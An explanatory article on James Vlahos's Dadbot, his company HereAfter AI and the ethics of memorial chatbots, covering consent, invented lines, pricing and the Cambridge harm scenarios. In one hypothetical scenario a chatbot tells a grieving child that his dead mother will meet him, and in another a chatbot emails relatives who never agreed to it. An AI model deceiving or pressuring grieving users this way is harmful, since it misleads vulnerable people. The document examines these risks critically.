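# James Vlahos and the ethics of memorial chatbots

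## The Dadbot, a chatbot of Vlahos's dying father

In 2016 and 2017, the American journalist James Vlahos built a chatbot of his father, who was dying of lung cancer. He named it the Dadbot. It is an early example of a memorial chatbot (also called a griefbot or deadbot), a program that converses as a particular person, either one who has died or one who expects relatives to consult it after his or her death. According to the podcast page *James Vlahos of Hereafter AI Discusses Avatars That Preserve the Memories* (2020), Vlahos studied journalism at the University of Oregon and has written for publications including The New York Times, GQ and Wired. The page traces his interest in chatbots to a Commodore PET computer in the 1980s. In 2019 he published *Talk to Me*, a book about voice computing, and co-founded HereAfter AI. *The rise of 'grief tech'* (Bryce, 2023) describes HereAfter AI as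 a service whose users record memories for family and friends to question.

Vlahos defends memorial chatbots but thinks the person portrayed should take part willingly and the chatbot should not make up things that person never said. Both issues came up while he was building the Dadbot, which did not fully meet the second condition.

### Where the sentences come from

There are three ways to make a memorial chatbot, and they differ in where its sentences come from. In a scripted chatbot, the maker writes or chooses every line in advance and sets rules for when each one appears. A retrieval system answers a question by finding and playing an existing recording. A generative system composes new sentences, nowadays usually with a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations of it (the technology behind ChatGPT). *Can you really talk to the dead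 using AI?* (Nieto McAvoy, 2025) describes an industry that ranges from text chatbots to voice avatars, but the medium matters less to the ethical dispute than who composed the words.

Suppose a daughter types "Do you love me?" A scripted chatbot can answer properly only if its maker foresaw the question. A retrieval system can play an answer if her father recorded one, though perhaps years earlier and in another mood. A generative system will almost always produce a reply in roughly the right style, but he may never have said anything like it. So the first two tend to fail by having no suitable answer, and the generative one by giving a false one. The categories overlap somewhat, since a scripted chatbot can contain recordings, as the Dadbot did, and a human scriptwriter can invent lines as freely as a language model can.

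Rose Eveleth, host of the podcast *Flash Forward*, interviewed Vlahos alongside Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, a data scientist in Washington state who had built a generative system modeled on his own father. Ahmad wanted his children to have some experience of a grandfather they would never meet. He began the project after his father's death, using more than 2,000 transcripts drawn from chats, letters, emails, audio and video. He wanted the system to produce new sentences that his father might plausibly have said. Vlahos instead relied mostly on phrases from interviews his father gave while he was alive.

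### How Vlahos built it

The project began as an oral history. John Vlahos learned that he had stage 4 lung cancer in April 2016, when he was 80, and one of his sons suggested recording his life story, as the news site Scroll.in reported. James ran the sessions. There were more than a dozen of an hour each according to Scroll.in, but twelve of an hour and a half according to the philosopher Davide Sisto in *Chatting With the Dead*. Both put the transcript at 91,970 words, or about 203 single-spaced pages. John talked about his Greek family, his studies at Berkeley, his marriage and his work as a lawyer, and he sang and told jokes.

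Sisto traces the next step to an article Vlahos read about two Google researchers who had fed some 26 million lines of film dialogue into a neural network. When they asked the resulting chatbot about the purpose of life, it answered, "To live forever." Vlahos did not build a generative system like theirs. He had recently reported for The New York Times Magazine on Hello Barbie, a talking doll, and had shadowed the staff of PullString, the company behind its dialogue. PullString was about to release its authoring software to the public, which would let people with no coding background write conversational characters. Vlahos first thought of making one of himself. He told Eveleth that he lost interest because the result would only have been a "weak simulation of me", and the person he wanted to capture was his father.

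In an NPR interview transcribed in Texas Public Radio's *Creating A 'Dadbot' To Talk With A Dead Father* (2017), Vlahos explained how he scripted the bot. He typed a line for it to send, listed every reaction he could think of from a user, and attached a next line to each. Repeating this produced a branching tree. According to IBTimes UK's *Say hello to Dadbot*, the tree opened with brief greetings and then branched into chapters of John's life, such as the student newspaper, the law firm, the stadium press box and the amateur stage. Some branches depended on the user's stated mood or identity. Vlahos's mother, for example, got reminders of holidays she and John had taken decades earlier. When PullString added support for audio, Vlahos put in clips of his father's voice.

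During the NPR interview Vlahos ran a conversation on Facebook Messenger, the app through which the Dadbot worked. It went roughly like this:

1. Vlahos greeted his father and announced that he was back. A greeting is the easiest input to foresee, and the program returned a prepared tease: "Jamie, I thought I smelled something suspicious in the air."
2. To an inquiry about how he was doing, Vlahos answered that he was pretty busy. The reply began with the remark that life "does not always allow you to take a breather", which fits a user who has no time, and went on to report that John was "just swell". Presumably Vlahos had written a branch for people who say they are busy and another for people who say they are well.
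3. He asked for a song. The program sent a short text, "go Bears", and then an audio file of John singing a University of California football song at Stanford's expense.
4. After the song came a typed question asking for the audience's verdict, which handed the turn back to the user and narrowed what he was likely to type next.

The software matched Vlahos's words against patterns he had written and sent back responses he had stored, without composing anything itself.

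A scripted chatbot needs a stock reply for when nothing in its script matches. The magazine Alta reported two exchanges that show the difference between a prepared answer and this fallback. Vlahos had prepared for "Where are you now?", and the Dadbot replied that, as a bot, "I exist somewhere on a computer server in San Francisco." When he asked "Do you love me?", the screen showed "Whoops, I missed you there." That is an awkward answer to get from one's father, but it is honest in a way, because it makes plain that the program has no answer. A generative system would very probably have returned a yes.

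Vlahos told Eveleth that it took six months of mostly full-time work to get the Dadbot to "a baseline of working OK". He had unwittingly fitted the script to his own way of talking, so when a computer science graduate student tried it and typed unexpected things, the replies were idiotic. Vlahos was angry at the student for not going easier on the bot and felt something like pity for it, even though he had typed in its lines himself and knew exactly how it worked.

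### What John Vlahos agreed to

In his 2017 Wired article, *A Son's Race to Give His Dying Father Artificial Immortality*, Vlahos wrote that when he explained the plan, his father shrugged and said "OK". McLeod (2019), in *Will Our Data Lead Us To The Virtual Afterlife?*, gives a warmer account, in which Vlahos began with the blessing of his father and the family, and both parents liked the idea of an interactive way to pass on John's stories. McLeod also notes that neither parent had ever used a chatbot. Both accounts can be true, because John could have been glad to have his stories passed on and still have had very little idea of what he was agreeing to.

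Eveleth's interview supports that reading. Vlahos said the project had not seemed real to his father until John saw it running, late in his illness. Vlahos did not think the program was ready, but he showed it then because John was declining fast. Vlahos sat between his parents, and as the three of them conversed with a program imitating John, John became confused about who was who. Vlahos said his father understood it properly by the end. John was not eager to use it again, but he liked that his children and their descendants would have it. The Wired article also describes him as glad that the grandchildren would have the stories.

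Most people portrayed by such programs have not had the chance to give informed approval, as John did. Ahmad's father, for example, died before work on his chatbot started. Still, John's informed approval came after months of building, when he was very ill and a refusal would have hurt his son badly, and the account of it comes from his son. John was also approving a chatbot for his family. Nine months after John died on February 9, 2017, Vlahos was presenting the Dadbot at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, according to Global News' *Grieving son turns his dying father into a chatbot for his phone* (2017). By then, NPR had also broadcast John's singing. There is no particular reason to think that John, an amateur actor, would have minded, but the "OK" he gave at the start can hardly have covered presenting the Dadbot at a conference.

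### Whose words they were

John's answers in the interviews were long, and chat messages are short, so his son had to cut them. In Wired, Vlahos worried about condensing his father's words, and worried more about adding lines that his father had not said but "likely would say". He probably could not have avoided adding some. The interviews supplied stories, but a conversation also needs greetings, reactions and changes of subject, and a man recounting his childhood in Greek-American California has no occasion to say most of those. The line about the server in San Francisco is plainly an addition, and a greeting that Scroll.in quotes, in which the bot addresses James as "the Botmaster", almost certainly is too.

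Even when the Dadbot used John's authentic phrases, his son had decided when they would appear. John used to say "well, hot dribbling spit!" to people who were getting above themselves. Vlahos told McLeod that he loved hearing the phrase come up at a surprising moment, and was proud of having programmed that. He also described the pleasure of working out how his father would have responded to being teased in different situations, which is what a novelist does with a character.

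Vlahos's mother saw the problem when she tried the program, and asked whether it was inventing things. Vlahos told Eveleth that John's own verdict was "that sounds like me. Those are things that I've said". This is the best evidence for the Dadbot's authenticity, but John was vouching only for the part of the script he saw that day and for lines he recognized as his own. He was not approving new lines written for him, and his son kept working on the program after John died.

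Vlahos described the Dadbot to Eveleth as almost a new form of memoir, which seems to be the best defence of what he did. Biographers also condense and arrange, and nobody accuses them of forgery. But a biography has the biographer's name on the cover and is written in the third person. The Dadbot's messages to the family were in the first person, under John's name, with real recordings mixed in among the typed text, and only James could have told one from the other. Eveleth adds that people behave differently with friends, parents, children and bosses, and that a bot made by James's brother would have been different.

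### The relatives who used it

Before he started, Vlahos feared that the bot would be good enough to remind the family of John but far enough off "that it gives them the creeps", as quoted by IBTimes UK. The family's reactions were mixed. His mother used it once and, according to Global News, asked for access again. Other relatives smiled, and some teared up when they heard John's actual voice. Vlahos's wife found it jarring, he wrote in Wired. His seven-year-old son asked to talk to it. Eveleth, however, describes a son who was unimpressed, and Sisto reports that Vlahos's son sometimes wrote to the bot and got replies.

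Beyond the general family blessing that McLeod mentions, nobody had asked these people beforehand whether they wanted the bot to exist, and they did not all want the same thing from it. The child is the hardest case because, although he asked for the conversation himself, a seven-year-old cannot easily tell a recording of his grandfather from a line his father typed. Vlahos had mixed feelings too. He told Global News that the bot made him happy but was sometimes upsetting, because it reminded him of his father but was not him.

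### Second thoughts about a better Dadbot

Vlahos expressed mixed views about the bot in 2017. In Wired he wrote that he might have found "a better way to keep my father alive", and that after his father's death he increasingly wanted to keep improving the bot and make it more human. He imagined a future bot that would know a life in far more detail and be "emotionally perceptive". But he was unsure that he would want a perfected version that could generate new speech as his father.

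The Dadbot takes up only a small part of *Talk to Me*. Star Tribune's *Business Bookshelf* (2019) calls it tangential to most of the book, and quotes Vlahos's expectation that it would be a "paltry low-resolution representation" of his father. By 2019 Vlahos had mostly made up his mind about replicas of the dead. In *Dadbot, Wifebot, Friendbot*, an essay adapted from the book, he writes that replicating his father "was never the goal" and that the notion gave him the creeps. He expects companies to sell avatars with synthetic voices and animated bodies, but does not want to go that far himself. Nor did he want a version of his father that kept learning about the world and reacting to his son's life as it happened. He wants to preserve "genuine facts and memories" and people's actual voices. His position was less tidy in 2017, when he was at least willing to write of keeping his father alive.

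Much of the essay concerns money and permanence, which Vlahos had not needed to think about when working alone. A company could give the chatbot away and profit from what mourners tell it, seriously risking their privacy. Or it could charge a yearly fee and keep raising it, until customers had to choose between paying and switching off their closest reminder of a parent, who would in effect die a second time. The company could also disappear. This had partly happened to Vlahos when Apple bought PullString. He could still run the Dadbot on his own computer, but friends and relatives elsewhere could no longer reach it. He calls permanence the biggest hurdle for the whole enterprise, and points out that printed photographs and words on paper can last for centuries.

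Readers of the Wired article had begun asking Vlahos for chatbots, including a man with cancer whose daughter was six months old and a teacher in India whose son had just died after being hit by a bus. The man could have sat for interviews as John did, but the teacher's son could no longer consent, and any chatbot of him would have had to draw on other people's memories or whatever messages he had left. Vlahos does not draw this distinction in the essay. He did tell McLeod that a replica made from emails and texts would be "very distorted and incomplete", since so much of what people text is about being home at six and picking up milk, but this objection concerns accuracy rather than consent.

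James Vlahos stated his standard more sharply in May 2020. TNW's *How tech is defying death* (2020) quotes him as saying that an avatar must always make clear that it is not the real person, and that he is more comfortable when it uses content the person actually recorded or wrote, "rather than synthesizing new responses, which is deceptive". The Dadbot meets the first requirement, at least for a user who thinks to ask where John is. It fits the preference for the person's own words less well. No machine synthesized its responses, but James had written some of them himself, and a grandchild reading the messages would have been no more able to identify those than ones written by a language model.

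## HereAfter AI, a service that plays back recorded answers

HereAfter AI mostly avoids the Dadbot's problem of added lines, because relatives hear the person's recorded voice instead of reading messages that a son may have written. Vlahos told Bryce that the transcript of his father's interviews had been "a great, but inert resource". The company lets families who cannot spend months writing a script explore such material by asking questions.

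### How a question leads to a recording

In the HereAfter AI app, an automated interviewer suggests topics to a person who wants to leave memories behind. According to its App Store listing, the app has hundreds of prompts on subjects including childhood, family, career and personality. The speaker picks a prompt and records an answer. He or she can also upload photographs or record something that none of the prompts covers. The app files the recordings by subject, and the speaker decides which relatives and friends may hear them. The company calls the finished collection a Life Story Avatar (in 2020 Vlahos still called it a legacy avatar).

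When a relative asks a question aloud, the software searches for a recording on that subject and plays it. In an example from HereAfter AI's FAQ, someone asks "What is your earliest memory?", sees a picture of the speaker's childhood home, and hears about playing in the backyard with a bright red ball.

The company's public descriptions do not explain how its software matches questions to recordings, but the method is probably much like that of StoryFile, a Los Angeles company that offers the same service on video. *The Myths and Mess of Conversational Video AI* (Robertson, 2026) describes a week of fieldwork there in 2023. Speech recognition detects the viewer's question. The software then searches a database of tagged clips for a matching "variant", presumably one of several wordings of the question that a clip answers, and plays the most relevant clip. "Where were you born?" and "Where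 did you grow up?" might therefore lead to the same story.

StoryFile has its subjects record stock responses for questions that match no recorded answer, along with greetings, goodbyes, and footage of themselves nodding as if listening. Staff discussed whether software could synthesize this filler so that recording sessions could focus on stories. One employee suggested synthesizing "yes" and "no" as well, but wondered "how can you label what's authentic and what's not?" Synthesizing "yes" is much more serious than synthesizing "hello," which would do little harm, because "yes" is a complete answer to questions like "Do you love me?"

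### Charlotte Jee's test on her living parents

The journalist Charlotte Jee tried HereAfter AI with her parents, Paul and Jane, who were alive and well in London. *Technology that lets us speak to our dead relatives has arrived* (Jee, 2022) begins, "My parents don't know that I spoke to them last night." A human interviewer had questioned them over Zoom, for more than four hours each according to Jee's *Talking dead*. The company later used software for most of this interviewing.

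Yin Nwe Ko, who retold a later version of Jee's article for a Myanmar newspaper, describes the first conversation. Jee opened the service through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and chose her mother. Jane's voice greeted her and asked how she was. Jee answered and returned the question, and after a long pause the program replied that it was doing well. She remarked that it sounded unnatural. The program did not react and played its instructions, which told her to wait until it had finished talking and to keep her answers to a few words. Then it offered her a choice of childhood, career or interests. These scripted parts were awkward, but the voice sounded relaxed once the program got to Jane's memories, told in her own words.

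Paul's replica did well with a harder question. When Jee asked what the worst thing about him was, it answered that he was a perfectionist who could not stand untidiness, which was a challenge when married to Jane. It then played his laugh, and for a moment Jee forgot that she was not talking to her father. It handled other exchanges badly. When she asked about her mother's favourite jewellery, the program apologized for not understanding and suggested that she rephrase the question or change the subject. When she told the replica that she was feeling sad, it cheerfully answered "Good!"

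Presumably the script expected her to say that she was well. The voice was Paul's, but he would hardly have answered his daughter like that. So a retrieval system can misrepresent someone by playing a real recording at the wrong moment, even though it composes nothing itself. Jee could laugh at such an obvious mistake, but a daughter would have more trouble noticing one if she asked what her father thought of her husband and heard something he had said about another son-in-law.

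Recordings can also mislead when the software chooses the right one. Jee notes that her mother, Jane, is not really as untidy as Paul said, so relatives who hear only his replica will get an unfair picture of her. Vlahos has had the opposite problem with customers who want to leave out the unflattering parts of their lives. He told TNW that he had "struggled with this a bit", and that he advises them to include some of the difficult details because the avatar will seem more real.

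Jee's parents agreed to take part, apparently out of lockdown boredom or to humour their daughter. John Vlahos showed similarly little enthusiasm when he first said "OK". This lack of enthusiasm is probably normal, since the people who most want such a recording are usually those who will outlive the speaker.

Jee held about a dozen conversations with the replicas. She found the experience uncomfortable, especially at first, but was still glad to have the recordings. She learned stories she had never heard, and saw how complex her parents were only after a stranger interviewed them. Much of that benefit came from the interviews, and four hours of ordinary audio would have provided it too. The software let her ask about her father's worst quality and hear the answer without searching through the tape.

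The replicas could not talk about anything new. WUNC's *Building an AI afterlife*, a radio programme with Jee as a guest, mentions that they could not give Jee present-day advice. They also gave everyone the same answers. Justin Harrison, who founded a competing service called You, Only Virtual, regards this as the main defect, because people talk differently to each person they know. He built a chatbot of his mother from five years of their messages to each other. It cannot tell him about her life, but he does not mind, because he wanted to preserve her way of writing to him. To do that, the chatbot has to compose new sentences, so Harrison has no guarantee that his mother said what he reads.

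### Opting in, and recordings made by someone else

In March 2023 Vlahos told Bryce about two limits on HereAfter AI. Speakers must opt in to an interview and can choose who has access to the result. The AI also must not be "making stuff up", because that could be "a horrible and deceptive experience for relatives later on".

He relied on interviews because he thought they were more accurate, echoing his earlier complaint about emails and texts. People share a lot about themselves on social media, he said, but only in "very specific shards", whereas a personal biographer would take them back through their lives and ask what made them who they are. Interviews also help with consent, because a company can hardly interview someone for four hours without their cooperation, whereas it can collect their posts and messages without their knowing.

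HereAfter AI's standard service requires the speaker to record in the app, but according to its FAQ, the company can in some cases make a custom version from "high quality life story recordings that were made by someone else". The FAQ does not mention any need for the recorded person to approve, or even to be alive. Suppose a local museum interviewed a woman in 1995 about her working life, and she died in 2010. Her family could apparently ask for a custom version, even though she never agreed to answer her grandchildren's questions through an app or chose who could listen to the interview.

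The company may well check for permission, since it handles these requests individually by email. A custom version could also be proper. John Vlahos sat for his interviews before his son proposed a chatbot, and later approved the idea. But someone has to ask the person for permission, which is impossible after their death. The teacher in India who wrote to James Vlahos about his son's death could have qualified under the FAQ's wording if he had owned a long, good recording of the son.

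### The plan for a language model

Vlahos also told Bryce that he hoped to make the avatars better at conversation by adding a large language model that would use only what the speaker had recorded. Such a model could not converse as freely or on as many subjects, he said, but it would not be "randomly sourcing information" from strangers on the internet.

Whether this would break his rule depends on what the model does. Take the recording about the red ball, and suppose a grandson asks whether his grandmother was happy as a child. There are at least three ways to use a language model here:

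- The model recognizes that the question is about childhood and plays the recording. It has composed nothing.
- The model answers in the first person that she used to play in the backyard with a red ball. The sentence is new, but the information is hers.
- The model answers that yes, she was very happy, and loved playing ball in the backyard. It has used no outside source, and the answer is plausible, but she never said that she was happy.

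Limiting the model to recorded material keeps out facts from elsewhere, but it does not prevent the third answer, because the model can still draw conclusions from the facts it has. A grandson would want to know whether his grandmother or the software had drawn them. Even the second answer conflicts with what Vlahos said in 2020, when he called synthesizing new responses deceptive and made no exception for accurate ones. By 2023 he seems to have cared more about whether the content was true than about whether the person had spoken the words. That view is defensible, since an honest paraphrase is not a lie, but a paraphrase in the first person, perhaps in a copy of the grandmother's voice, would seem to be her own words.

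The disagreement is clearer when the speaker gladly accepts new sentences, as Michael Bommer did. Grieshaber and Hadero interviewed Bommer, a 61-year-old entrepreneur near Berlin who was dying of colon cancer, for *Mourners can now speak to AI versions of dead friends and relatives* (2024). He worked with a friend's company, Eternos, which records a customer reading 300 phrases, copies the voice, and charges $15,000 to set up a generative system. Bommer trained his system further with sentences in German. When he pretended to be his wife, Anett, and asked about their first date, the system produced a reply in his voice about remembering the date "very, very well" and having met online.

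Nobody tricked Bommer, and Anett sat beside him during the interview and knew what the program was. If Vlahos objects only to deception, it is hard to say who would be deceived here. The best reply on his behalf is that Anett could know she was talking to a machine and still be unable to tell which details her husband had given it, a problem she would not have with a recording.

### Two researchers record their own memories

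HereAfter AI does not appear to have carried out the plan, at least up to 2025. In *Synthetic afterlives*, Kidd and Nieto McAvoy (2025) tested the service alongside Almaya, Séance AI and You, Only Virtual. They found that in HereAfter AI and Almaya, AI organized and retrieved the recordings "without generating new material". They spent about two days on each of the four services and used their own data to avoid exposing grieving people to the systems. For HereAfter AI and Almaya, they recorded 20 memories each. They took their screenshots in autumn 2024 and revised their comparison in June 2025.

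Almaya also partly addresses the problem of new sentences. Its chatbot has its own name, Alma, and acts as a guide to the person's videos. A language model in that role could chat fairly freely about the recordings without anyone mistaking its words for the dead person's.

The two generative services were noticeably less accurate. You, Only Virtual asked for a description of the person and then kept repeating it in conversation. Séance AI asked for the date and cause of death, and when the researchers entered drowning as the cause, it avoided the subject and used cheerful emojis. Some of the systems' answers contained invented memories. These results support Vlahos's preference for recordings, although none of these services was the carefully confined model he had in mind.

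Kidd and Nieto McAvoy found that the archival services produced memories that were "too flat, too rigid, too tame". HereAfter AI let them choose prompts, edit their answers and adjust voice preferences, but its preset categories limited how they could express themselves. Although the app lets speakers talk about whatever they like, a tired or elderly speaker will probably take the suggestions offered, and a story that fits no obvious subject may be hard for a relative to find later. The researchers also noticed that they changed their tone depending on which loved ones they imagined listening.

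They also complain more broadly that these companies turn remembrance into a product. In a shorter article about the same research, Nieto McAvoy points to subscriptions, free tiers that lead to paid ones, and partnerships with insurers and care providers, and adds that platforms harvest emotional and biometric data to keep people engaged. Only some of these remarks about the industry clearly apply to HereAfter AI, which does charge subscriptions. According to its App Store listing, the app may collect usage data, contact details and the recordings themselves, but this does not establish that the company uses them to keep mourners engaged.

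The walkthrough has obvious limits as a test. Kidd and Nieto McAvoy doubted the value of these services before they began, and they tried HereAfter AI as speakers preparing for their own deaths. A daughter who has not heard her father's voice for three years may not mind much that the service sorts his stories into categories.

### Prices, cancellation and "forever"

In his 2019 essay, before he had much of a company to defend, Vlahos worried about firms that exploit mourners' data or keep raising their fees. Since then, he does not seem to have said publicly how HereAfter AI should deal with those temptations, so the company's terms are the best guide.

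When asked whether it will sell customers' information to other businesses, HereAfter AI answers "Nope. Never." Relatives listen for free, so the company earns nothing directly from longer conversations.

The App Store listing prices HereAfter AI's subscription plans at $3.99, $5.99 and $7.99 a month, which the company bills until the customer cancels. Each speaker needs a separate plan, so recording two parents costs twice as much. Customers can instead make a single payment of $159.99 for the middle plan or $199.99 for the top one, called Unlimited. The Unlimited payment equals about 25 months of that plan's subscription. Grandchildren may want the recordings in twenty years, and the monthly fees over that time would come to more than $1,900, so the single payment is by far the better deal. It also removes the risk that the fee will rise.

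Interactive access requires a subscription, so a family that stops paying loses it. The FAQ does not cover whether the company then deletes the recordings or how long it keeps them. Only customers on the Unlimited plan can ask for ordinary audio files. A family could lose access in the weeks after a death if the bank closes the dead person's account and payments stop. An authorized relative can take over the payments, but has to know about them. Eleanor Wood, a widow who appears in MyJoyOnline's *The man who turned his dead father into a chatbot*, had to phone more than two dozen companies after her husband died.

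In its App Store listing, the company invites customers to imagine a place where their memories "could live forever", and ends with "Your forever." Its FAQ says more modestly that it "plans to be around for a long time" and will let every customer download the recordings if it has to shut down. That promise is useful, but the customer may be dead by then, and the FAQ does not extend it to relatives with free listening accounts. The family would also get only audio files, without the software that answers questions, which would leave them with the inert resource that Vlahos started with, though in the customer's own voice.

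The risk is real. By June 2024 StoryFile, one of the best-known companies in the field, had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, the American procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes its debts. Grieshaber and Hadero reported that it owed creditors about $4.5 million. Its chief executive, James Fong, was optimistic about its future and said it was setting up a "fail-safe" system to give families access to all their material if the company folded.

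HereAfter AI was probably still operating in 2026, but the evidence is limited. In November 2025, University of Colorado Boulder (2025) named it among startups that already help people make posthumous versions of themselves from recorded clips. Apple's App Store still listed the app in April 2026, with a 2022 copyright line and an average of 1.5 stars out of 5 from eight ratings, too few to judge the service by. However, an app can stay listed after its maker has stopped working on it. The FAQ is at least partly out of date, since it describes the iPhone version as coming soon. It is unclear whether the company was still accepting new customers in late 2026, which a family would need to know before choosing between the monthly plan and the $199.99 payment.

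## Three Cambridge scenarios of harm, set against Vlahos's rules

Vlahos requires that the speaker opt in and that the software not make things up. Neither rule covers whether the relatives want a memorial chatbot. Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska of the University of Cambridge treat the relatives' agreement as equally important in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024). Hollanek is a technology ethicist, and Nowaczyk-Basińska studies how technology shapes people's experience of death and grief.

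The Cambridge paper distinguishes three roles. The data donor is the person whose messages, recordings or other data go into the chatbot, with or without their agreement, though "donor" is an odd word for someone who never agreed. A data recipient holds such data, usually because the donor sent it to them. A service interactant is someone meant to talk to the chatbot. With the Dadbot, John Vlahos was the donor and James was both recipient and interactant, while James's mother, wife and son were only interactants. These distinctions make it clear that John, by saying "OK", could not decide anything for his wife or grandson.

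The authors use design fiction, which means inventing a product in enough detail for people to judge it as if it were on sale. They made up three companies with taglines, mocked up a website, a Facebook advertisement and a phone screen full of notifications, and wrote a story about each company's users. They say all three products are already technically and legally possible. Because the authors chose how each story ends, the stories show how harm could happen but not how often it does. One plausible case in which everyone follows a rule and someone still suffers is enough to reveal a gap in the rule, but the frequency of harm matters much more when deciding how strict the law should be.

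The paper mentions the Dadbot and HereAfter only in a list of attempts at technological "immortalization". The University of Cambridge, in its press release, named HereAfter and Project December as platforms that recreate the dead with AI for a small fee. The pairing is misleading because Project December is a generative system, whereas Kidd and Nieto McAvoy found that HereAfter AI only retrieves recordings.

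Vlahos does not appear to have replied to the paper, which came out on May 9, 2024, though he was speaking to the press at about that time. Greek Reporter's *The Greek American Who Turned His Dead Father Into a Chatbot* (May 22, 2024) draws on a BBC article about him. In what is apparently the same article, republished by MyJoyOnline, he calls the Dadbot a "wonderful interactive compendium" and does not mention the Cambridge scenarios.

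### MaNana, a chatbot that advertises

Bianca is 35 and lives abroad. Her grandmother Laura died seven years ago, and Bianca is no longer grieving but still misses her. On Instagram she sees an advertisement for MaNana, which simulates dead grandmothers for company and entertainment. She cannot afford 50 euros a month, so she chooses the free version with occasional advertisements. She uploads Laura's texts and voice messages. The chatbot reproduces Laura's accent, dialect and typing errors, and at first Bianca is very impressed.

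Then her free trial of the premium version ends. One evening she calls the chatbot while cooking carbonara from Laura's recipe, and it advises her to order a portion from a delivery service instead. Bianca feels she has disrespected her grandmother. She wants to say a proper goodbye to the chatbot, but MaNana lets users delete only their own accounts.

Vlahos's opt-in rule would have prevented all of this, because Laura died before such services were widely known and never agreed to one. He is stricter here than Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, who want companies to encourage donors to give explicit consent but would not forbid Bianca's chatbot. Under their proposal, the company would ask her questions as she built it, such as whether Laura had ever talked about how she wanted people to remember her. Someone longing to hear her grandmother again could easily click past such questions. Spitale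 and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, credit the Cambridge authors with requiring the donor's consent or at least the next of kin's permission, but the 2024 paper requires neither.

Project December has already done much of what MaNana does. In 2021 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that Joshua Barbeau had used it to talk with a simulation of his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier. The service then ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, until OpenAI cut off its access for breaking safety guidelines. Project December suspended operations, then returned with its own technology and continued offering to "simulate the dead". Even under OpenAI's policy, as quoted from 2023 in the Cambridge paper, a company could simulate a private person without consent if the chatbot was clearly labeled as "simulated" or "parody".

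The advertisement is a separate problem. Vlahos's accuracy rule would exclude it only because Laura would never have recommended a delivery service. Suppose Laura had willingly recorded her memories and praised a brand of pasta in one of them. The manufacturer could pay the company to play that clip whenever Bianca asked about dinner. Laura would have opted in and every word would be hers, but the company would still be using her voice to sell pasta to her granddaughter.

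The Cambridge authors object to such advertising mainly because it offends the donor's dignity. They acknowledge that scholars of human rights and medical ethics have criticized dignity as vague, but they rely on it because the usual concerns about users, such as mental health, cannot apply to someone who is dead. Hollanek gave a more practical reason in the press release: people may form strong emotional bonds with a simulation and so become easier to manipulate. He recommended there that designers prevent advertising through these chatbots, but the paper's closing recommendations do not include this.

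HereAfter AI charges for its plans, so it needs advertisers less than a free service would, and nothing in its public descriptions suggests that it carries advertisements. However, its promise never to sell customers' information would still allow it to advertise to their relatives.

### Paren't, a dead mother's chatbot for her son

Anna is dying of a rare illness, and she and her husband decide to protect their young son, Sam, by not telling him. She uploads messages, photographs, videos and recordings to an app called Paren't, then trains its chatbot by talking to it and adjusting its answers. Sam is eight when she dies. After the funeral his father tells him that his mother has gone to a better place but that he can chat with her online whenever he likes.

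The arrangement seems to help, but the father does not notice that some of the replies confuse his son. When Sam refers to his mother in the past tense, the chatbot corrects him: "Mom will always be there for you." Later it starts to describe meeting him in person.

Anna took part more fully than John Vlahos did, so the opt-in rule makes no difference here. The accuracy rule would exclude the promise of a meeting because it is false. It might well allow the other sentence, because many dying mothers would say it and a retrieval system could play it in Anna's own voice.

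Vlahos's 2020 rule that an avatar must make clear it is not the real person comes closer to addressing the problem. He had always been clear about this, telling Texas Public Radio in 2017 that "my real dad is gone" and that the family had to mourn him. But he also told TNW that technology like HereAfter can help the bereaved because "death becomes at least slightly less final". An eight-year-old might take that literally, though an adult will understand what he means.

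Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think that explaining the technology may not be enough to protect children, so they want only adults to use these services. They cite the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who spent more than thirty years watching children play with digital toys such as Tamagotchis and Furbies and found that children were willing to treat them as "alive enough" to befriend. They also cite the psychologist Jesse Bering, whose team found that even very young children believe the mind can survive the body's death. None of this research tested what happens when a grieving child talks to a simulated parent, and Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska say that the consequences are unknown. They place the burden of proof on companies, arguing that children should not use these chatbots because no company can show that its own is harmless to them.

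In Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital 'ghosts' of the dead?*, Nowaczyk-Basińska was asked which scenario was the most dystopian and chose this one. She added that a family might one day use such a chatbot to hide a parent's death from a child. By 2025 she would consider a narrow exception. In Science News Explores' *This researcher investigates the risks of digitally cloning the dead*, she said that if grieving children ever use these chatbots, specialists such as psychologists should supervise them in carefully designed therapeutic settings.

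This is the clearest conflict with Vlahos, whose own seven-year-old used the Dadbot and whose company suggests grandchildren as listeners. But the two sides may have different children in mind. Sam has just lost his mother and does not fully understand that she is dead. A girl born ten years after her great-grandmother's death is not grieving for her, and a recording about the woman's schooldays is unlikely to make the girl think the woman is still alive. Nowaczyk-Basińska seems to accept something like this, since in the same interview she suggests that children could learn from chatbots of historical figures, provided there is permission to use the data. An adults-only rule treats the great-granddaughter like Sam. A better test would be whether the child is mourning the person, though a company can check a user's age much more easily.

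### Stay, a farewell gift that nobody asked for

Henry is 67 and in palliative care. He secretly makes a chatbot of himself with a service called Stay, partly as a farewell to his adult children, Rebecca and Simon, and partly so that his grandchildren can get to know him. A few days after his funeral, Rebecca and Simon both receive an email inviting them to talk to the chatbot.

Simon would rather grieve in his own way and ignores the link. Stay then sends him a stream of reminders and updates, including emails composed by the chatbot. Rebecca finds the conversations comforting at first, but they soon exhaust her. She feels guilty about stopping, because her father wanted this, and she worries about what would happen to the chatbot. Eventually she asks the company to deactivate it. The company refuses, because Henry paid in advance for twenty years and switching it off would break its contract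 with him.

Henry clearly opted in. The scenario would work just as well if Stay were a retrieval system that used only words from his own recordings. Vlahos's rules therefore don't help Rebecca and Simon, whose complaint is that nobody asked them.

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska use this scenario to argue for mutual consent, the principle that both the donor and the interactant must agree. They say a company should get relatives' explicit consent before introducing them to a chatbot and let them withdraw at any time. They also want conversations to happen only on dedicated platforms, with no notifications outside them and no chatbots of private people on social media.

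Vlahos has argued that people have always used technology to remember the dead, and he gave TNW the examples of writing, recordings, photographs and films. The comparison works well for a collection that relatives can consult when they choose, but not for Stay, which emails Simon to ask why he has not used it. HereAfter AI seems closer to a photograph album, because people who are invited have to register for a listener account before they can hear anything. HereAfter AI does not say in its FAQ whether it sends reminders to those who never register.

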